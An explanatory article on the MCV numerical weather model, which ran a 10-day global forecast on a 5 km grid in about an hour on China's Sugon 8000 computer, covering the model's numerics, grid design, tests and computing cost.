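# China's Sugon 8000 supercluster and the 10-day global weather forecast computed in under an hour

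## What was announced, and how a computer forecast is made

In numerical weather prediction, a computer starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state and solves the equations of atmospheric physics in short time steps until it reaches the day being forecast. On 15 September 2026, at an event in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou, the Earth System Modeling and Prediction Centre (CEMC) and Sugon, a Chinese manufacturer of high-performance computers, announced that a new numerical model had computed a 10-day global forecast in about an hour. CEMC, which is part of the China Meteorological Administration (CMA), develops the model.

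The model is called MCV, after the "multi-moment constrained finite volume" method it uses to solve its equations. It computes the atmosphere at points about 5 km apart, a distance known as the grid spacing, though press reports usually call it the resolution. The forecast ran on the Sugon 8000, a computer in Zhengzhou that Sugon describes as having 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Accelerators are processors, such as GPUs, that do many simple calculations in parallel. The forecast used 3,840 of them, just under 4% of the machine, according to 赵 (2026), *国家超算互联网发布气象领域重大应用成果*, a report for the newspaper China Science Daily that calls them "cards", as is usual in Chinese.

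The published times differ slightly. Sugon (中科曙光) claimed less than an hour in its own article, *世界级成果亮相！国产算力应用取得重大突破* (2026). 赵 gives "within about 1 hour" in one paragraph and "within 1 hour" in another. None of these accounts gives a figure in minutes, so "about an hour" is the safest reading. The difference hardly matters to a weather service, but the announced time is too imprecise for ranking models by speed to within a few per cent.

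Most English-speaking readers will have learned of the forecast from the state news agency's article, Xinhua's *China's AI supercluster completes 10-day global forecast in under an hour* (2026), published on 18 September. The "AI" in the headline describes the computer. The Sugon 8000 can train and run neural networks, but it can also do the more precise arithmetic that physical simulation needs, and it made this forecast by physical simulation. Xinhua calls the model it ran, MCV, a "numerical model". Learned weather models, which are neural networks trained on past weather data to predict the next state of the atmosphere, finish a 10-day forecast in minutes, so an hour would not be newsworthy for one of them.

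*极端天气频发，气象预报冲向“5公里分辨率”* (郑, 2026), an article for the business news outlet Yicai, reports that MCV uses AI within the physical simulation itself. China's older model used AI only as an aid, for instance in preparing the starting data and processing the results. The article does not specify which part of the physics uses AI, or whether the version that ran in Zhengzhou included it. MCV may therefore include some learned components, but it still forecasts the weather by solving equations.

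### From observations to a forecast

A forecast begins with measurements. An explainer in the magazine 新民周刊 (2024) lists ground weather stations, satellites, radar and aircraft among the sources, and describes forecasting as a sequence of data collection, numerical modelling and judgement by human forecasters. The measurements are plentiful but unevenly spread, with stations concentrated in rich, populated regions and few in oceans and deserts. Satellites measure radiation, from which temperature and humidity have to be inferred. A model needs values for wind, temperature, pressure and moisture at every point of its grid, and no observing network can supply them all.

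Data assimilation fills the gap. It starts from a short forecast made a few hours earlier, which gives a value everywhere, and corrects it with the new observations to produce the starting state, weighting the forecast and each observation by its reliability. Suppose the earlier forecast puts the temperature at some point at 12 °C, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer there reads 14 °C, with a typical error of 1 degree. The standard weighting is the inverse square of the error, so the thermometer counts four times as much as the forecast and the best estimate is 13.6 °C. Real systems do this for millions of observations together. They also spread each correction to neighbouring points and related quantities, since a wrong temperature usually means a wrong pressure and wind nearby.

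The grid spacing limits how much detail the starting state and the forecast can hold. The Earth's surface measures about 510 million square kilometres, so a grid with one point for every 5 km by 5 km square has roughly 20 million points. The model also divides the air above each point into layers. It averages out anything much smaller than the grid spacing. Bu Jingde, Sugon's chief engineer for high-end computing, gave the example of a 1,000-metre mountain west of Zhengzhou, which a model with a 20 or 30 km grid might treat as a 200-metre rise, missing the air currents that the mountain sets off. Those currents matter because air forced up a slope cools and can drop its moisture as rain.

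The model then moves the whole grid forward in time. If *q* stands for some quantity at a grid point, such as temperature, and *R* for the rate at which the equations make it change, the simplest possible step is

*q*(new) = *q*(old) + Δ*t* × *R*

where Δ*t* is the length of the step. A point at 10 °C that is cooling by 0.6 degrees an hour will be at 9.99 °C after a step of one minute. The program recomputes *R* from the new state, since the wind has shifted slightly and different air is now arriving, and takes the next step. Working models use more careful versions of this rule, but the repetition is the same. With one-minute steps, to take a round figure, a 10-day forecast would need 14,400 of them, and the model could not begin any of them before it had finished the one before.

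Two parts of the program supply the rates of change. The dynamical core handles the air's motion, pressure and temperature, which the grid can represent directly. In an interview for 陶 (2026), *国产算力赋能，我国气象数值预报业务化能力迈入第一梯队*, an article on the trade site IT168, Jiang Qingu, a senior engineer at CEMC, compared the core to a sports car's engine and the numerical method to the way of building that engine. The other part is a set of parameterizations, formulas that use the values on the grid to estimate the combined effect of processes too small for it to represent. A gust of turbulence or a single small cloud fits between the grid points, but thousands of them together warm, dry and slow the air.

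Rain shows how the two parts depend on the grid spacing. Chen Qiying, CEMC's chief scientist, told 陶 that at 12.5 km the model often forecast a local downpour as only moderate rain, because it spread the rain over too large an area, and that at 5 km it can reach the intensity of a rainstorm. Chen is describing a model her own centre developed, but the mechanism is uncontroversial, because the average rainfall over a large grid square is lower than the peak inside it.

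At intervals during the run, the model writes its results to storage. Other programs turn them into maps and local values, which forecasters compare with other models and with the weather they observe. Weather services repeat this process on a fixed schedule. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency's handbook *令和７年度数値予報解説資料集*, the agency's global model has a grid spacing of about 13 km and 128 layers. It runs four times a day, forecasting 264 hours ahead from 00 and 12 UTC and 132 hours ahead from 06 and 18 UTC. Daily and weekly forecasts, typhoon forecasts and aviation weather reports all use its output. So do other models, including an ocean wave model and a finer regional model, which uses it for the weather entering its area. Forecasters call a model operational when it runs on a schedule like this and people rely on its output. A late run is then a serious failure, because it delays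 every forecast and model that depends on it.

The reported hour covers the middle of this chain. The announcement gives it as the time for the "forecast calculation", which ordinarily means the run from an existing starting state to day 10, including both the dynamical core and the parameterizations. *我国又一科技领域全球领先！国产算力应用爆发* (三北, 2026), an article for the technology outlet Zhidongxi, reports that the team adapted the dynamics, the physics and the interpolation routines to the accelerators, so the figure covers more than one favourable part of the program. The hour probably also includes writing the results, because Sugon lists faster storage among the improvements that made the run possible.

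The reported time of under an hour does not include collecting the observations or the forecasters' work. Whether it includes assimilation, a heavy calculation at any large centre, is less clear. Neither Xinhua nor Sugon mentions assimilation in describing the run or says where the starting states came from. The timing probably began after assimilation. If so, the wait between the last observation and a finished forecast would be longer than an hour, but neither source gives the difference.

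### From GRAPES to MCV

China's weather service has been building its own global models for a quarter of a century. The Global and Regional Assimilation and Prediction System (GRAPES) project began in 2001, and its global model entered operational use on 1 June 2016, according to *Review on development of a scalable high-order nonhydrostatic multi-moment constrained finite volume* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020). Its present-day successor is called CMA-GFS, and 三北 gives the grid spacing of both models as about 12.5 km.

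Li and colleagues judged that GRAPES performed "reasonably well" in daily use, but they saw two basic weaknesses. Its grid follows the lines of latitude and longitude, which meet at the poles, so grid points are much closer together there than at the equator. A finer grid makes this difference worse and makes it harder to spread the work over a modern supercomputer. The equations of GRAPES also do not guarantee that the total mass of the atmosphere stays constant, so the model needs an added correction. The MCV method was the proposed replacement. Li Xingliang, the review's first author, is now a deputy director of CEMC and helped explain the result to reporters in September.

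It is unclear when the method became a forecasting model. According to 陶, the forecasting system was completed during the five-year plan that ended in 2020, and results on how well it scales to many processors followed in 2023. The 2020 review describes only a prototype of a three-dimensional global core, with preliminary results, that could serve as the base for a full model. In 陶's later account, "system" may mean an early version. Development continued. The programme of a national conference on numerical prediction, *2025年全国数值预报技术交流研讨会论文名单* (2025), lists a talk by a CEMC researcher on new ways to step the MCV equations through time and another on extending the model upwards into the middle atmosphere.

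Leaders of CEMC and Sugon had already signed a strategic cooperation agreement in May 2025 to bring MCV to Sugon's accelerators, according to 陶. At the time, Sugon was developing the Sugon 8000 and already maintained the computers that run the weather service's daily forecasts. CEMC had good reason to want accelerators, since it estimates that the same 5 km forecast would take about 21 hours on conventional processors.

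Moving the whole weather model to the new hardware took more than a month. *告别“重建设轻应用” 国产算力基础设施跑出世界级应用成果*, a report in the financial daily Securities Times (证券时报), stresses that the result came little more than a month after the machine formally went into service, which is correct for the machine itself. But the agreement was already sixteen months old by the time of the announcement, and Bu told the same newspaper that Sugon had started its application projects while it was still building the computer.

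A national five-year plan for meteorology also set targets for forecasting. The weather administration published it on 2 July 2026, having issued it jointly with the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planning body (钛媒体, *《全国气象发展“十五五”规划》印发*). Its general aims for 2030 include world-class forecasting ability and the deep integration of AI into meteorology, and one of its main projects is numerical prediction of the Earth system (高, 2026, *《全国气象发展“十五五”规划》印发*). The targets quoted by 证券时报 for the global model are a grid spacing of 5 km for weather and 25 km for climate, with useful forecasts up to 9 days ahead. 赵 adds targets of 1 km for regional forecasts and 500 metres for selected areas.

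郑 gives MCV's goals as grid spacings of 3 to 5 km for the globe and 200 to 500 metres for regions, compared with 12.5 km and 1 km for GRAPES. Research models elsewhere have run on global grids finer than 5 km. Li Xingliang told 陶 that scientists can go to 1 to 3 km or finer, but that 5 km was chosen because a service that must run every day has to take into account how much computing it needs.

The announcement's "10 days" is the length of the calculation, while the plan's "9 days" is how far ahead the forecast must still have a stated amount of skill. A computer can carry a forecast to day 10, or to day 30, even if the last part doesn't resemble the actual weather. Faster computing helps with the length of the calculation but doesn't guarantee skill. The September run reached the plan's grid spacing, in a test, within three months of the plan's publication. Whether MCV has also reached the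 9-day standard has to be judged from the checks on its forecasts. Li Xingliang told reporters only that the 5 km model's predictability in winter is on a par with the international level. 证券时报 added, in its own words, that this comes close to the plan's target.

### Status since the announcement

In September, CEMC and Sugon claimed that the 5 km model had met the time standard of the leading operational centres and passed quality checks on a batch of forecasts. They did not claim that it had gone into service. 覃 (2026), in *郑州算力再获重大应用成果*, a report for the Zhengzhou Daily, explained that the result must still go through continued testing in operational use before it can gradually become a public service. 河南日报's *气象领域国产算力重大应用成果在郑发布* (2026), from the provincial newspaper Henan Daily, gives the same order of events. The team also completed a trial simulation at 3 km, which is even further from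 daily use and, according to 日照新闻网's *我国算力基础设施支撑前沿科研应用取得重要突破* (2026), has not entered operations.

This stage matters because a weather service cannot wait for a machine to come free or start a failed job again, as researchers usually can. Bu told 证券时报 that in the flood season, an interrupted model run or a storage fault delays forecasts and disaster warnings. A run that finishes within the hour shows that the model can be fast enough, but it takes months of runs at fixed times, through different seasons and with real equipment faults, to show that it will be fast enough consistently.

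Some of the coverage did not make clear that MCV was not yet in daily service. 三北 compared MCV's 5 km resolution with the 9 km of the European centre's model and the 13 km of the American one, both of which were in daily service, and concluded that China had moved ahead of them.

A month later, on 12 October, 陶 still described the achievement as meeting the time requirement for operational forecasting, and did not say when the model would enter service. 赵 (2026), in *“风清”AI全球短中期集合天气预报系统，过审！*, reported on 16 October that a different CMA system, Fengqing, had passed its operational review. Fengqing is a learned model that produces a set of alternative global forecasts. The review panel, which included experts from the numerical prediction centre and from Sugon, found that it meets the conditions for operational use. The October accounts of MCV mention no such review.

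## How the MCV model computes the atmosphere

Li and colleagues saw two weaknesses in GRAPES that explain much of MCV's design. One was that grid points crowd together at the poles. If points are 5 km apart at the equator, every circle of latitude has about 8,000 of them. On a typical layout, the last circle is 2.5 km from the pole, and its points are only 2 metres apart. At the 12.5 km spacing of GRAPES, the points on the last circle are about 12 metres apart. Refining the grid from 12.5 to 5 km therefore raises the ratio of the widest spacing to the narrowest from roughly 1,000 to 2,500.

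With grid points so close together, a simple time-stepping method would need extremely short steps, because air should not cross more than about one grid spacing per step. GRAPES avoids this by tracing each parcel of air back to where it was one step earlier, and by finding the new pressure from a single equation that links every point on the globe. Solving that equation requires repeated communication across the whole machine, which takes a larger share of the running time as the number of processors grows.

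The other weakness of GRAPES is that total mass drifts, because the model predicts a scaled pressure instead of air density. The added correction restores the total but doesn't return the air to the places that lost it. It also requires a sum over the whole globe, which is more of a burden on a finer grid spread over more processors.

Jiang Qingu of CEMC told 陶 that the centre builds the new core with a numerical method it developed itself. The basic formulation goes back to a 2009 paper by S. Ii and Feng Xiao. Xiao, of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, worked with the centre and Xi'an Jiaotong University to turn the method into a model of the global atmosphere, and he co-wrote the centre's main papers on the core.

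### Three values in each cell

The method is easiest to follow in one dimension. Let *q* be the amount of something per unit length, such as the density of air in a long pipe, and let *f* be its flux, the amount passing a given point per unit of time. If the air moves at a steady speed *u*, then *f* = *uq*. Whatever leaves one stretch of the pipe has to arrive in the next, which gives the conservation law

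∂*q*/∂*t* + ∂*f*/∂*x* = 0

In words, *q* falls wherever the flux increases along the pipe, since more then flows out than in.

The program divides the pipe into cells of width Δ*x*. A conventional finite-volume model stores one number per cell, the average of *q*. The third-order version of MCV stores three point values: *q*₁ at the left edge, *q*₂ in the middle and *q*₃ at the right edge. Neighbouring cells share the value on their common edge, so 100 cells need 201 numbers, not 300. Exactly one parabola passes through the three points, and its average over the cell is

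*A* = (*q*₁ + 4*q*₂ + *q*₃)/6

The averages and the edge values are the "moments" in the method's name, and the conservation law gives a rule for each. The average changes only by what crosses the two edges:

d*A*/d*t* = −(*f*₃ − *f*₁)/Δ*x*

At the edges themselves the conservation law applies directly. If *g* stands for the slope of the flux, ∂*f*/∂*x*, then

d*q*₁/d*t* = −*g*₁ and d*q*₃/d*t* = −*g*₃

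The middle value has no such rule of its own. It has to change in whatever way keeps the average right, and this is the constraint that the word "constrained" refers to. Solving the formula for *A* gives *q*₂ = (3/2)*A* − (1/4)(*q*₁ + *q*₃), and putting in the rates above gives

d*q*₂/d*t* = −(3/(2Δ*x*))(*f*₃ − *f*₁) + (1/4)(*g*₁ + *g*₃)

In a simple example, a cell runs from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1, the speed is 1, and the values are 0, 0.25 and 1, which lie on the curve *x*². The flux equals *q* because the speed is 1, and the slopes at the two ends are 0 and 2. The average is (0 + 1 + 1)/6 = 1/3, the exact area under the curve. Nothing enters on the left and one unit per unit of time leaves on the right, so the average falls at a rate of 1. The middle value changes at a rate of −(3/2) × 1 + (1/4) × (0 + 2) = −1. The true solution is the same curve sliding to the right, (*x* − *t*)², which also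 starts to change at a rate of −1 at *x* = 0.5. The two rates agree exactly because the data lie on a parabola. With other shapes the rule makes an error, which shrinks as the cells get narrower.

The rule for the average also conserves mass. Two neighbouring cells share one edge value and therefore one flux, so if 0.3 units leave the left cell through that edge, exactly 0.3 units enter the right one. In the sum over all cells, every interior flux appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. A closed surface such as a sphere has no outer edges, so the total mass stays constant except for rounding errors. The forecast can still be poor, because the scheme can conserve mass while moving air to the wrong place.

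One quantity is still missing: the slope of the flux at a shared edge. The parabolas of the two cells have the same value there but usually different slopes. Choosing between them is a version of what mathematicians call a Riemann problem, which asks how two different states behave when they meet. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A nonhydrostatic atmospheric dynamical core on cubed sphere*, use the formula

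*g* = ½[*g*(left) + *g*(right)] − ½*a*[*s*(right) − *s*(left)]

where *s* is the slope of *q* in each cell, *g*(left) and *g*(right) are the matching slopes of the flux, and *a* is the speed of the fastest wave. With a speed of 1 and slopes of 2 on the left and 3 on the right, the result is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. That is the slope in the left cell, as it should be, since the air arrives from the left. The 2020 review by Li and colleagues gives the formula without the second ½. The same numbers would then produce 1.5, which matches neither cell, so the 2022 version is evidently the correct one.

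Sound is the fastest wave in the atmosphere, at around 340 metres per second, while most weather travels at a few tens of metres per second. Using the full speed of sound for *a* would smooth the fields more than necessary, so Chen and colleagues set *a* to the wind speed plus only a fifth of the speed of sound.

After computing all the rates, the program advances the values with a Runge–Kutta method, which calculates the rates several times within each step and combines them. In a third-order scheme, halving the cell width cuts the error to about an eighth. Chen and colleagues raised the horizontal scheme to fourth order, so that halving the width cuts the error to about a sixteenth. They did this by fitting the curve in each cell through one extra point, the middle of the neighbouring cell.

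In two dimensions, the program applies the same rule along the rows and columns of points in each square cell. Each cell has nine points: one in the centre, four on the sides and four at the corners. Neighbouring cells share the points on their borders, so the grid has about four points per cell. The distance between adjacent points is half the width of a cell.

A parabola fitted across a sharp boundary, such as a front or cloud edge, overshoots the jump and can produce negative humidity. Many models suppress such ripples by adding artificial diffusion, which needs tuning. In a 2020 seminar talk at the European weather centre, *Development of a scalable high-order conservative nonhydrostatic model*, Li, Chen and colleagues list several "limiters" for MCV, rules that flatten the curve only where it would overshoot. One limiter chooses between two candidate curves at each edge. In a test with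 a smooth wave, its measured order of accuracy rose from 3.80 to 3.99 as the grid became finer, so it removed ripples without reducing accuracy where the flow was smooth.

### Six patches and no poles

The core uses a cubed-sphere grid to avoid having poles. The grid is built by placing a cube inside the globe, drawing a square grid on each face, and projecting the lines outwards from the centre onto the surface. This gives six identical patches with almost evenly spaced points. With 80 cells along each side of a patch, the smallest cell has 71% of the area of the largest. Refining the grid further hardly changes that figure, whereas on a latitude-longitude grid the difference in cell area keeps growing.

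The grid is now weakest along the twelve edges where patches meet, because its lines bend there. The program surrounds each patch with one layer of extra "ghost" cells and fills them by interpolating from the neighboring patch. One layer is enough because each fitted curve needs little information from outside its own cell. Points on an edge belong to two patches, or to three at a corner, and the program averages the patches' results.

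Li and colleagues also tried two other grids. The Yin-Yang grid joins two overlapping pieces of an ordinary latitude-longitude grid, each without its poles. The icosahedral grid covers the globe with hexagons and twelve pentagons. They compared the grids by simulating a steady wind with the shallow-water equations, which treat the atmosphere as a single layer of fluid. The wind should not change, so any change after five days is error. The table gives the average error in the height of the fluid, in parts per million.

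| Points on the globe (approx.) | Yin-Yang | Cubed sphere | Icosahedral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1,680 | 1,290 | 663 |
| 9,700 | 213 | 159 | 82.7 |
| 39,000 | 27.1 | 19.9 | 10.3 |
| 155,000 | 3.42 | 2.50 | 1.29 |

Each row has twice as many points in each direction as the one above, and the errors fall by a factor of about eight, as expected for a third-order method. The hexagonal grid was about twice as accurate as the cubed sphere for the same number of points. Li and colleagues still chose the cubed sphere because its regular rows of square cells make programs faster and simpler, and because it conserves mass exactly, unlike the overlapping Yin-Yang grid.

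The bent grid lines caused visible errors on coarse grids. In a test with a narrow jet stream, a false pattern of four waves appeared around the globe, probably one for each patch edge that the jet crossed. With four times as many cells along each side of a patch, the jet remained satisfactorily balanced.

### Vertical motion and the length of a step

Many global models rely on the hydrostatic approximation, which assumes that the pressure at every height exactly supports the weight of the air above:

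∂*p*/∂*z* = −*ρg*

Here *p* is pressure, *z* height, *ρ* density and *g* now the acceleration of gravity. The assumption is excellent for a low-pressure system a thousand kilometres wide in an atmosphere whose weather reaches up only 10 to 15 km. It fails for a thunderstorm, which is about as tall as it is wide and in which air accelerates upwards. A 5 km grid begins to represent the larger storms directly, so the model needs an equation for that acceleration. In a vertical slice of the atmosphere, with horizontal wind *u* and vertical wind *w*, the equation is

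∂(*ρw*)/∂*t* + ∂(*ρuw*)/∂*x* + ∂(*ρw*² + *p*)/∂*z* = −*ρg*

If the vertical wind is negligible, every term containing *w* drops out, leaving hydrostatic balance. Models that keep these terms are called "nonhydrostatic". The core developed by Chen and colleagues predicts density, momentum in three directions, and density multiplied by a measure of temperature adjusted to remove the effect of pressure. Pressure is then calculated from the density and the temperature.

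The upward acceleration is a small difference between two large forces. In one of the tests in the review by Li and colleagues, a bubble of warm, moist air reaches an upward speed of 14 metres per second after 1,000 seconds, an average acceleration of about 0.014 metres per second squared, or roughly one 700th of gravity. A numerical error of a fraction of a per cent in either force would therefore produce a false acceleration like that in a storm. To reduce such errors, the core subtracts a reference atmosphere at rest, in which the two forces balance, and works mostly with the departures from it.

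Another drawback of nonhydrostatic equations is that they describe sound waves moving up and down. The layers near the ground may be only dozens of metres thick, and sound crosses them in about a tenth of a second. Chen and colleagues put the longest time step for a simple scheme at less than one second, which is far too short for a useful forecast.

The model solves this by treating the two directions differently, with explicit steps for the horizontal and implicit steps for the vertical. An explicit step computes the new state from the old one alone, like the stepping rule in the previous section. An implicit step uses the rate of change at the end of the step, which is not yet known, so the model has to solve an equation to find the new state. Suppose a disturbance *q* dies away at a rate *kq*, with *k* = 1 per second, and the step is 10 seconds. The explicit rule gives *q*(new) = *q*(old)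 × (1 − 10), which is nine times as large as before and has the wrong sign. With repeated steps, the error grows without limit. The implicit rule gives *q*(new) = *q*(old)/(1 + 10), which is inaccurate but small and stable. Vertical sound waves have almost no effect on the weather, so the model needs to keep them stable but doesn't need to compute them accurately.

The core therefore takes explicit steps in the horizontal and implicit ones in the vertical, a combination known as HEVI. The implicit part also includes gravity. The length of the step then depends only on the horizontal spacing. In principle, the implicit equation needs several rounds of correction, but Chen and colleagues found that using just one hardly changed the result and saved a good deal of computing.

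HEVI suits a large computer because each processor holds a piece of the globe's surface and all the air above it. The implicit equation links only points in the same vertical column, which are all on one processor, so solving it requires no communication. The explicit part needs values from neighbouring cells, so processors with adjacent pieces swap the values along their common border in a step called halo exchange. Unlike GRAPES, the model does not have to solve an equation for the whole globe.

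An earlier version of the core, described in *A global nonhydrostatic dynamical core on cubed sphere* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), used MCV in all three dimensions, with 27 points in each cell. Because some of these points lay on the ground, the model needed even finer layers near the surface to keep the calculation stable. The parameterizations would also have had to supply values at the top and bottom of each layer as well as in its centre. In the 2022 version, the same researchers replaced MCV in the vertical with a simpler finite-difference scheme that still conserves mass and stores values only at the centres of the layers. This reduced the formal accuracy somewhat but made the core easier to use with existing parameterizations.

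### Tests on simplified atmospheres

Developers test a new core on idealized cases before they use it to forecast real weather. They can compare its results with an exact solution in some cases and with published results from many other models in others. Chen and colleagues ran six tests on the 2022 core, most of them with points 1° apart, or about 110 km at the equator.

In a 15-day test, the core carried a regular pattern of four large waves round the globe without the pattern breaking up, and the total mass changed by no more than rounding error. A run with points 3° apart differed by less than 1% from one with points 1° apart. In a test with a steady, balanced wind, the errors shrank at the fourth-order rate that theory predicts.

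Another test starts with a small disturbance in a jet stream, which grows into a series of low-pressure systems over nine days. The test has no exact solution, so Chen and colleagues compared their runs with their finest one, which had points 0.25° apart. The errors in surface pressure were 0.37 hPa at 1.5°, 0.20 at 1°, 0.14 at 0.75° and 0.07 at 0.5°. These errors are small compared with the normal surface pressure of about 1,000 hPa, but making the grid three times finer reduced them only about fivefold. In theory, a fourth-order method should reduce them 81-fold. Part of the reason is probably that the theoretical rate applies to smooth fields, while growing storms form sharp fronts. In real weather, a finer grid is therefore likely to reduce errors much less than the theoretical rate implies.

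The core also ran for 1,200 simulated days with a very simple substitute for the physics, which pulls the temperature towards a fixed pattern and slows the wind near the ground. Averages over the last 1,000 days agreed well with those of an established spectral model. The test of flow over a mountain ridge shrinks the Earth to one 500th of its radius, so that nonhydrostatic effects appear on a grid with a manageable number of points. Published models disagree somewhat on this test, and MCV's results were close to those of ENDGame, the British weather service's core. In a test where a large mountain sets off waves around the globe, the wind field contained some numerical ripples by day 15, although the main pattern matched the published one.

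The core has a setting that controls how strongly it damps vertical motion. In these tests, Chen and colleagues set it to 0.1 for the mountain ridge, where they wanted an accurate vertical wind, to 1 for most of the large-scale cases, and to 4 for the 1,200-day run, where stability mattered more. A forecasting model cannot be tuned to each case in this way, because the real atmosphere contains thunderstorms and continent-sized waves at the same time. None of the papers gives the value used in the forecasting version.

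The speed tests are older and used a simpler, shallow-water version of MCV. Li and colleagues report running it on a computer that combined ordinary processors with an earlier type of accelerator. On a fixed grid of 112 million cells, they went from 54 processes to 384, or from 3,726 processor cores to 26,496. The program became about 6.2 times faster, which is 86.7% of the 7.1-fold speedup that perfect scaling would have given. When they enlarged the grid along with the number of processes, from 54 to 486, the efficiency was 99.7%. Adding the accelerator to the ordinary processor made the code 2.56 times faster.

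The fixed-grid test used cells about 2.3 km wide, a finer horizontal grid than the September forecast used. But it had a single layer and didn't solve a vertical equation or compute clouds or radiation. The results show that the horizontal part of the method spreads well over many processors, though they are much weaker evidence that a complete weather model would.

### Compared with other methods

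A spectral model describes each field as a sum of waves that span the whole globe. This is extremely accurate for smooth fields, so Li and colleagues often used a spectral solution as their reference. However, it requires a lot of communication between processors, because every wave depends on values across the globe and the program has to convert between waves and grid points at each step. Waves also represent abrupt features poorly. In one test, the spectral reference had false ripples around the foot of a mountain that did not appear in the MCV solution.

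Spectral-element and discontinuous Galerkin methods are more similar to MCV. Both fit a curve inside each cell and exchange data only between neighbouring cells. Spectral-element methods also share the values on cell edges, as MCV does. Li and colleagues see exact conservation as MCV's advantage over spectral-element methods, but other developers have built spectral-element models that conserve mass too, so the two methods differ more in how directly they achieve it.

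Discontinuous Galerkin methods keep separate values on the two sides of every cell edge. They conserve mass in each cell, and their order of accuracy is easy to raise. However, a third-order scheme in one dimension needs three values per cell where MCV needs two, and it has to take shorter time steps. In an analysis of simple wave motion, Li and colleagues found that MCV could take steps twice as long. But the extra values usually make a discontinuous Galerkin scheme more accurate for the same number of cells.

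In their seminar slides, Li and colleagues present MCV as a compromise between these methods and conventional finite-volume methods, which are simple and conserve mass but are hard to extend beyond second-order accuracy. This seems fair, because a third-order MCV scheme needs little more than a parabola and a balance of fluxes, yet is more accurate on smooth flows than a second-order scheme. MCV's main disadvantage is that few people have experience with it. The same few researchers wrote nearly all the papers on the atmospheric version and made most of the comparisons with other methods.

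### Work since 2022 and the September version

Gravity and pressure balance exactly in the equations but only approximately in a program, which replaces the equations with differences between layers. *A well-balanced multi-moment constrained finite volume method for nonhydrostatic atmospheric models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) rewrites the gravity term so that the two forces also cancel in the program. In one-dimensional tests, an atmosphere at rest stayed at rest to within rounding error, even on a coarse grid, and small disturbances travelled through it correctly. A two-dimensional test with a warm bubble also worked, but the abstract reports no test on the globe.

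Zhao, Chen and Li (2026), in *A multi-moment finite volume scheme for nonhydrostatic atmospheric dynamics*, returned to the hexagons that had done best in the comparison of grids. Their cells are hexagonal prisms, with the simpler finite-difference scheme in the vertical. A hexagon has seven known quantities, the values at its six corners and its average, but a quadratic surface has only six coefficients. The earlier hexagonal version added a cubic term to make the numbers match. Zhao and colleagues instead choose the quadratic surface that fits the seven quantities best overall, which reduces lopsided errors. The scheme reached third-order accuracy in three-dimensional tests. The researchers write that it can "readily" extend to a global hexagonal grid, so they had not yet built a global version.

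The forecast of September 2026 therefore almost certainly ran on the cubed sphere, although none of the September and October accounts names the grid. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a high-resolution forecasting model based on their core was under development, and its description matches that of the model used for the forecast. The seminar slides from 2020 list conservation, accuracy, adaptability to different grids and scalability as requirements for the model. Jiang gave 陶 the same four as the key features of MCV in October 2026. The model's full Chinese name in Henan Daily translates as "original high-accuracy scalable multi-moment atmospheric model".

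The 5 km figure could be the distance between points or the width of a cell, which is twice that distance. It is more likely the distance between points, since papers on the core usually quote that. In that case, each patch has about 1,000 cells along each side, and the globe has 24 million points in every layer. If 5 km is the width of a cell, there are four times as many points.

The announcement and the press reports leave out most of what a specialist would need to reproduce the run:

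- **Layers.** The number of layers and the height of the model's top are unpublished. The idealized tests used between 10 and 60 layers, while Japan's operational model has 128. Twice as many layers means about twice as much work.
- **Time step.** Chen and colleagues used 200 seconds at 1° and shortened the step in proportion to the spacing. The same rule would give about 9 seconds at 5 km, but nobody has published the actual value.
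- **Arithmetic.** Jiang told 郑 that weather models use 64-bit or 32-bit numbers, without specifying which MCV used in this run. Numbers of 32 bits halve the amount of data to move but carry only about seven significant digits instead of sixteen, so the total mass would also drift more.
- **Parameterizations.** In 2020, adding the physics to the core was still a task for the future, and no later source lists the formulas that the forecasting model uses for clouds, radiation and turbulence. The treatment of storm clouds matters most at 5 km, because the grid represents large storms partly by itself. A formula designed for coarser grids can count the same storm twice, and leaving the formula out can delay the rain or make it too heavy.

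## Why a 5 km forecast in an hour is hard

Even without those details, simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much computation the forecast needs. A 5 km grid has about 20 million columns of air, compared with 3.3 million at 12.5 km and 57 million at 3 km. MCV's cubed sphere probably has closer to 24 million columns at 5 km, but 20 million is close enough for the estimates below.

With 90 layers, a plausible number that CEMC has not confirmed, each quantity would have about 1.8 billion values. The core predicts five quantities, so one complete state of the atmosphere would take about 9 billion numbers, not counting moisture. A large computer can go through 9 billion numbers very quickly, but the forecast requires it to do so tens of thousands of times in a row.

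### How short the steps have to be

Because an explicit step uses old values only from a point and a few neighbours, a disturbance inside the program can spread only a short way in one step. If a real sound wave would travel farther than that in the same time, the new value leaves out something that should have affected it. The resulting errors grow from step to step until the forecast is useless. Richard Courant and two colleagues worked out the condition for avoiding this in 1928:

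*c*Δ*t*/Δ*x* ≤ *C*

Here *c* is the speed of the fastest wave, Δ*t* is the time step and Δ*x* is the grid spacing. *C* is a number, often near 1, that depends on the numerical method.

Sound travels at about 340 metres per second and crosses 5 km in about 14.7 seconds. If the model's time step can be no longer than that, a 10-day forecast (864,000 seconds) needs roughly 59,000 steps, and finishing in an hour leaves about 61 milliseconds for each.

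Those figures are illustrative. MCV's real step was probably nearer the 9 seconds implied by the tests of Chen and colleagues, which means computing 96,000 steps in less than 38 milliseconds each. Chen and colleagues put *C* at about 0.45, measured against the width of a whole cell, which is 10 km here. Their formula contains only the wind speed, but the speed of sound has to be added to it because the core also steps sound waves explicitly in the horizontal. For sound travelling with a jet stream of 100 metres per second, the limit is about 10 seconds, so the step could not be much longer.

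The Runge–Kutta method evaluates the horizontal part of the equations four times per time step, which leaves about 9 milliseconds per evaluation. In that time, every accelerator has to get new edge values from its neighbours and compute its own columns. The vertical equation and the parameterizations have to fit into the same hour.

*SD3* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes another global weather model with similar time steps, which runs on a Chinese GPU computer. Its shortest step is 2.25 seconds on a 1.5 km grid and 18.75 seconds on a 12 km grid, about half the time sound takes to cross one grid spacing. The model saves work by updating slower processes less often, every 90 seconds on the fine grid and every 225 seconds on the coarse one.

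### What a finer grid costs

Halving the grid spacing doubles the number of points in each horizontal direction, so there are four times as many columns. It also halves the longest allowed time step, so the model needs twice as many steps and does eight times the work. Jiang Qingu gave 郑 the same rule and added that the factor becomes about 16 if the number of layers also doubles. It would be 32 if thinner layers required shorter time steps too, but MCV avoids that by treating the vertical implicitly.

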